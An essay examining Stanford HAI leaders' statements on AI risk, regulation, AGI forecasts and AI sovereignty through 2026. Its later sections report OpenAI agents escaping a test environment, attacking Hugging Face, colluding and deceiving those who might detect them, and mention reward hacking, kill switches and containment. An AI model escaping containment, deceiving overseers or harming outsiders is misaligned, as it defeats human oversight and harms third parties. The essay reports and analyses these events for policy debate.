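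In the interviews that HAI lists on its site, Wald, who often speaks publicly about the Index, has focused more on competition with China. In April 2026 he and Sajadieh talked to the Washington Post about how much more enthusiastic the Chinese public is about AI than the American public. In May he discussed the two countries' competition in AI with Politico. Focusing on China is a natural way to interest officials in Washington, but it draws attention to one of the report's weaker calculations.

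The team wrote that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. These scores come from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. As with chess ratings, only the difference between two Arena scores is meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would not change which is better, but it would cut the gap from 2.7 percent to 1.6 percent. By the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time.

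That is still a small lead, so the team's conclusion holds for how much people like a model's answers, which is what Arena measures. Arena's scores do not show who is ahead on difficult research or long software projects, where a user's vote is a poor guide. The Associated Press was still citing the Index on China's rise in September 2026, six months after the team collected the scores.

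## What HAI's leaders have said about AI risk and regulation

James Landay has mostly warned about harms that AI already causes, while Russell Wald and Rob Reich have also discussed catastrophes it could cause. All three gave these opinions as individuals. HAI has mostly hosted the debate rather than taken part in it, though its staff have sometimes written about risk in the institute's name.

### Landay's four Ds

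Landay sat on a dozen panels at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. Afterwards, in Stanford HAI's *Davos 2024* (2024), he said that people there were talking less than before about superhuman or sentient AI. He thought they still paid too little attention to the real and current risks, which he called the four "Ds": deepfakes, disinformation, discrimination and displacement of jobs.

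He had a reason for each. Voters in New Hampshire had just received robocalls imitating Joe Biden. He said two people using AI could now run a disinformation campaign that once took hundreds. AI systems were known to discriminate by race, gender and age, and he saw little progress in fixing this. He did not expect AI to eliminate all jobs, but he expected it to displace many workers and spread the gains and losses unevenly. He proposed human-centered AI as the remedy.

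He said less about law. He reported that many people in Davos had spoken well of efforts to limit AI but did not know how to write rules that would stay useful as the technology changed. In July 2024 he commented in the San Francisco Examiner on SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harms. Stanford HAI lists the article without saying which side he took. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

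Landay seems to expect more from product design than from legislation. He told the consulting firm BCG that HAI works with companies because "the real change happens through people producing real products."

### The forecast of no AGI in 2026

In December 2025, Landay predicted that there would be no artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2026. He called this his "biggest prediction" in Shana Lynch's *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026*, a collection of forecasts by HAI's faculty.

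He did not define AGI, which makes his forecast hard to judge. People usually mean a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but some mean something much more powerful, and under that definition his forecast was very likely to be right. For example, the Hoover Institution's account of the conference it ran with HAI in April 2024 described an "all-powerful" AGI that could threaten humanity.

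The forecast also seems to have held up to early December 2026 by the usual definition, though probably by a smaller margin than he expected. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, said at Stanford in November that technically minded students had about a year left to contribute at the leading companies before AI took over the work of improving itself, according to *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026). This is some evidence for the forecast, because Coxon thinks AI is moving dangerously fast and still placed that point in the future. The forecast would be a much closer call under a looser definition, such as doing most well-specified computer work as well as a skilled person.

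Landay's forecast of "asymptoting", or leveling off, was less accurate. He thought developers had reached "some amount of peak data" because they were running out of text and much of what remained was poor. He expected them to put more effort into smaller, cleaner datasets and models that could learn from them. But in April 2026 his own institute's AI Index team listed accelerating capability first among its findings. Coxon also said that AI had improved enormously at philosophy despite little training data for it. That is only one researcher's impression, but it goes against the idea that a data shortage would hold models back.

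Landay's predictions about the economy were better supported. He expected companies to report few productivity gains outside areas such as programming and call centers. In November 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI's Future Is Still a Choice* quoted the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, a senior fellow, as saying he had "never seen such a gap" between what AI could do and "what's actually on the ground". Landay also thought the spending on data centers looked like a speculative bubble. It had not burst by that November, when the AI Index team reported that AI investment had passed $1 trillion.

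### What "AI sovereignty" means

Landay also predicted that AI sovereignty, a country's control over the AI it depends on, would "gain huge steam" in 2026 as governments tried to depend less on AI providers and American politics. He admitted the term was poorly defined and said HAI was working on it.

On February 17, 2026, Landay published *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* with Juan Pava, Caroline Meinhardt and Elena Cryst. They argued that governments were racing to control their AI futures but that unclear definitions were holding back progress on policy. Two examples that Landay had given in December show how governments could spend money on quite different things and call both sovereignty. One country builds its own large language model and decides how to train it, but may still have to buy foreign chips. Another keeps its data at home by running a foreign model on its own processors,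 but may need the foreign developer for the next version.

In July, Meinhardt, Pava, Caroline Yee and Landay followed this with a survey of the products that companies sell under the name. They advised policymakers to decide how much to depend on others, and on whom, instead of trying to become self-sufficient. Their advice is more specific than anything Landay said that year about AI safety. It is also closer to an institutional view than his interviews are, because he wrote it with HAI's policy staff and HAI published it as an issue brief.

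### "Less doomerism"

By May 2026, at the time of the merger, Landay sounded more urgent. He told Stanford HAI that the time left to shape AI had become "much, much shorter". He also linked safety to openness for the first time in these interviews, saying that nobody can tell whether an AI system is "safe or harmful" without knowing what is in it. He did not mention loss of control.

In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. On July 28, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, according to *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026). Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with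 a viral post about the risk of human extinction. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) said fears of losing control of AI had "burst into the national conversation".

Landay's response appeared in the San Francisco Examiner on September 16, under the headline "Stanford AI Expert Calls For More Transparency, Less Doomerism". In its notice of the article, HAI says only that he responded to "the latest round of AI doomerism" and discussed what policymakers should do about it. The timing suggests he had the summer's events in mind. HAI lists no other comment from him since July on the agents, a slowdown or regulation.

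The headline fits what he had said since 2024, and an undated notice on HAI's site, *Real AI Threats Are Disinformation, Bias, And Lack Of Transparency*, attributes much the same view to him. Editors usually write headlines, so "doomerism" may not be his word, but HAI's staff used it in their own summary. It is a dismissive label for a worry that some of HAI's professors partly share.

### Wald and Li

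Wald has been more willing to talk about extreme risks. He discussed them in an interview with Eliza Strickland of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. NAB Amplify, a broadcasting industry site, summarized the interview without giving its date. The interview most likely took place in 2023, since Wald was still director of policy and the European Union's AI Act was at least a year from ratification.

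Wald said he was "truly concerned" about existential risk and gave synthetic biology as his example. He said it could "create agents that we cannot control", meaning biological agents, and that there could be a lab leak. His fear was therefore of people using AI to make something terrible, rather than of AI escaping their control.

He wanted developers to disclose the data and computing behind their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. If a model did harm, investigators would then have a better chance of finding the cause. He also wanted to stop synthetic media from spreading widely, or at least to have it labeled. He thought companies that ask for regulation mostly do so to help write the rules now rather than have stricter ones forced on them later, and he wanted academics and civil society to have a say too. But he worried that very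 strict rules would hurt small companies more than large ones, and he liked Britain's approach because it gave more weight to innovation.

Fei-Fei Li has taken clearer positions on particular laws. She opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that it would harm academic and open-source work. She then helped lead an expert group for Newsom that in June 2025 recommended more disclosure by developers and more outside testing. According to *'Tools don't have independent values — their values are human values'* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), she regards AI as a tool whose values are those of the people who build and use it.

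### The panel on slowing AI down

In September, HAI discussed the summer's events in the first session of a new series, "Prompt Response". Wald moderated, and the speakers were Surya Ganguli, an applied physicist; Diyi Yang, a computer scientist; and Reich, the political philosopher. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, published on September 22, describes the discussion.

Wald began with the Hugging Face attack, in which several agents had appeared to coordinate, collude and even sacrifice themselves to complete their task. They also seemed to know that people might detect them, and they acted deceptively.

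Yang said researchers already knew about reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that satisfies its objective without doing what its designers wanted. She was more struck by the scale, with hundreds of agents working together for an extended period, and said researchers understood very little about the incentives behind such collective behavior. Ganguli thought groups of models were a different scientific problem from a single chatbot, because their interactions can produce behavior that no single model shows alone. He suggested the field might need a "new physics of agents".

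Reich was less worried by the coordination than by what looked like deliberate deception, described in the forensic reports by METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk. He added that there was not yet a mature science to explain how the most advanced models behave, and said, "I think we have genuine cause for concern."

The panelists proposed independent testing, more transparency, designing systems for safety first, public oversight and much more spending on research into how AI behaves. Universities would benefit from that spending, but the need for it is hard to dispute when researchers cannot explain what happened in July. In its account, HAI wrote that competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes a simple pause "increasingly difficult to imagine". This was the closest HAI came that month to giving its own view on a slowdown, and it addresses only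 whether a pause is feasible.

### Reich, California and the kill switch

On September 18 Newsom ordered California's government to develop independent oversight of AI companies and an emergency "kill switch" for the most advanced models. Five days later he named Reich to a four-person advisory group with Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment at Johns Hopkins University; and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office.

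Reich told Pinney (2026), in *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom’s AI advisory group*, that a test environment no agent could escape would be a "band-aid". He preferred better measurement of AI systems and better tools to help policymakers understand them. He also said that security is one of the oldest purposes of government and that states can try out policies before the federal government does.

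He may be too critical of secure test environments. Better measurement could take years, and until then developers need somewhere secure to run models they do not understand. He is right that containment alone would not help them understand why the agents behaved as they did.

The panel also discussed whether a kill switch could make advanced AI safer. Refineries and chemical plants have long used systems that stop a process when instruments detect a dangerous condition (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026, *AI Kill Switches*). Refinery engineers know in advance which conditions are dangerous and what to shut off. For AI, Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have not made clear who would use the switch, what it would turn off or when using it would be justified. A switch also works only if someone notices the problem in time, and the agents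 in July were taking steps to deceive the people who might notice. Independent evaluation therefore looks like the more urgent half of Newsom's order, because it could show operators what to watch for.

### The October conference and Coxon's visit

Landay and Li co-chaired HAI's fall conference, *Confronting Our AI Future* (Stanford HAI, 2026), on October 28. The keynote speakers were Jeff Dean, chief executive of DiscoveryLoop, and Audrey Tang, a cyber ambassador for Taiwan. HAI's description of the event focused on the anxiety of students who wonder which skills will last and of workers who fear that AI will replace them. The organizers wrote, "These fears are valid, but they are not inevitable," and called for tools that add to people's abilities and creativity. These are Landay's themes. Three months after the Hugging Face attack, the organizers did not mention loss of control in their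 description.

Twelve days later HAI sponsored a very different event, at which Reich interviewed Coxon in front of about 200 people. Coxon proposed that no more than 5 percent of AI computing power should go to training, with an international body monitoring chips to enforce the limit. Training produces new models, so a cap would slow progress while leaving most chips free to run existing ones. Monitoring also addresses a common objection, which Choussat and Khoja describe, that the United States could slow down but could not check whether China had.

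Reich asked whether the world was on the brink of an "intelligence explosion". When Coxon called political activism "kind of cringe", Reich asked whether he would prefer a benevolent technocrat. Reich was the interviewer, so his questions are weak evidence of his own opinions, and HAI did not endorse Coxon's by sponsoring the talk. HAI had already addressed such fears at its 2024 conference with Hoover, where the first day was mainly about catastrophic risks.

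HAI gave its strongest warning as an institution in *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (Stanford HAI, 2026), where it said that the systems needed to govern, evaluate and understand AI were "falling dangerously behind". This language is stronger than Landay's, but HAI did not call for any particular law there.

### Present harms and loss of control

There is a good case for Landay's priorities. Deepfakes and discrimination already have victims, so researchers can check whether a remedy helps them, which they can't do for a plan to prevent a superintelligence from taking over. Officials have limited time, and a dramatic threat can distract them from duller problems they know how to reduce. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), comparing AI to electricity and the internet, which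 changed the world without anyone needing to treat them as a separate species. Some work on present harms, such as outside testing, would also help against larger dangers.

The objection is that losing control of a very capable system might be impossible to reverse, so governments that wait until it is a present harm may have no chance to correct their mistake. The four Ds also leave out an important kind of failure, in which an AI system takes harmful actions its developers never intended. Deepfakes and disinformation come from people misusing AI, while discrimination and lost jobs come from how people build and adopt it.

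In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with OpenAI's test. This weakens the case for the list Landay gave in 2024. "We're no longer in the realm of the hypothetical," Reich told Pinney. Someone who puts present harms first should now count loss of control among them, at least on this scale.

The attack does not show that human extinction is likely. Outside investigators could still reconstruct what the agents had done, but they might not be able to do so with much more capable systems. In CBS News' *Risk of AI "going rogue is very real"* (2026), a Carnegie Mellon University professor who specializes in AI security called the risk real but the direst warnings misplaced. That view is compatible with "less doomerism", as long as that does not mean paying less attention to agents.

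Landay's remedies would help only partly. Community-centered design would have led OpenAI to consider that its tests could affect outsiders such as Hugging Face, but a design team cannot plan for behavior it does not foresee. Knowing a model's data and code would help investigators, but if Ganguli is right, someone would still have to test groups of copies to learn what hundreds of them will do together.

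Openness also has a drawback that Landay did not address in his May interview, where he asked for "open models" without saying whether he meant the most capable ones. A developer can shut down a model that runs in its own data centers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded. It also cannot recall one that a foreign government runs on its own processors for the sake of sovereignty, so California's kill switch would be of little use in either case.
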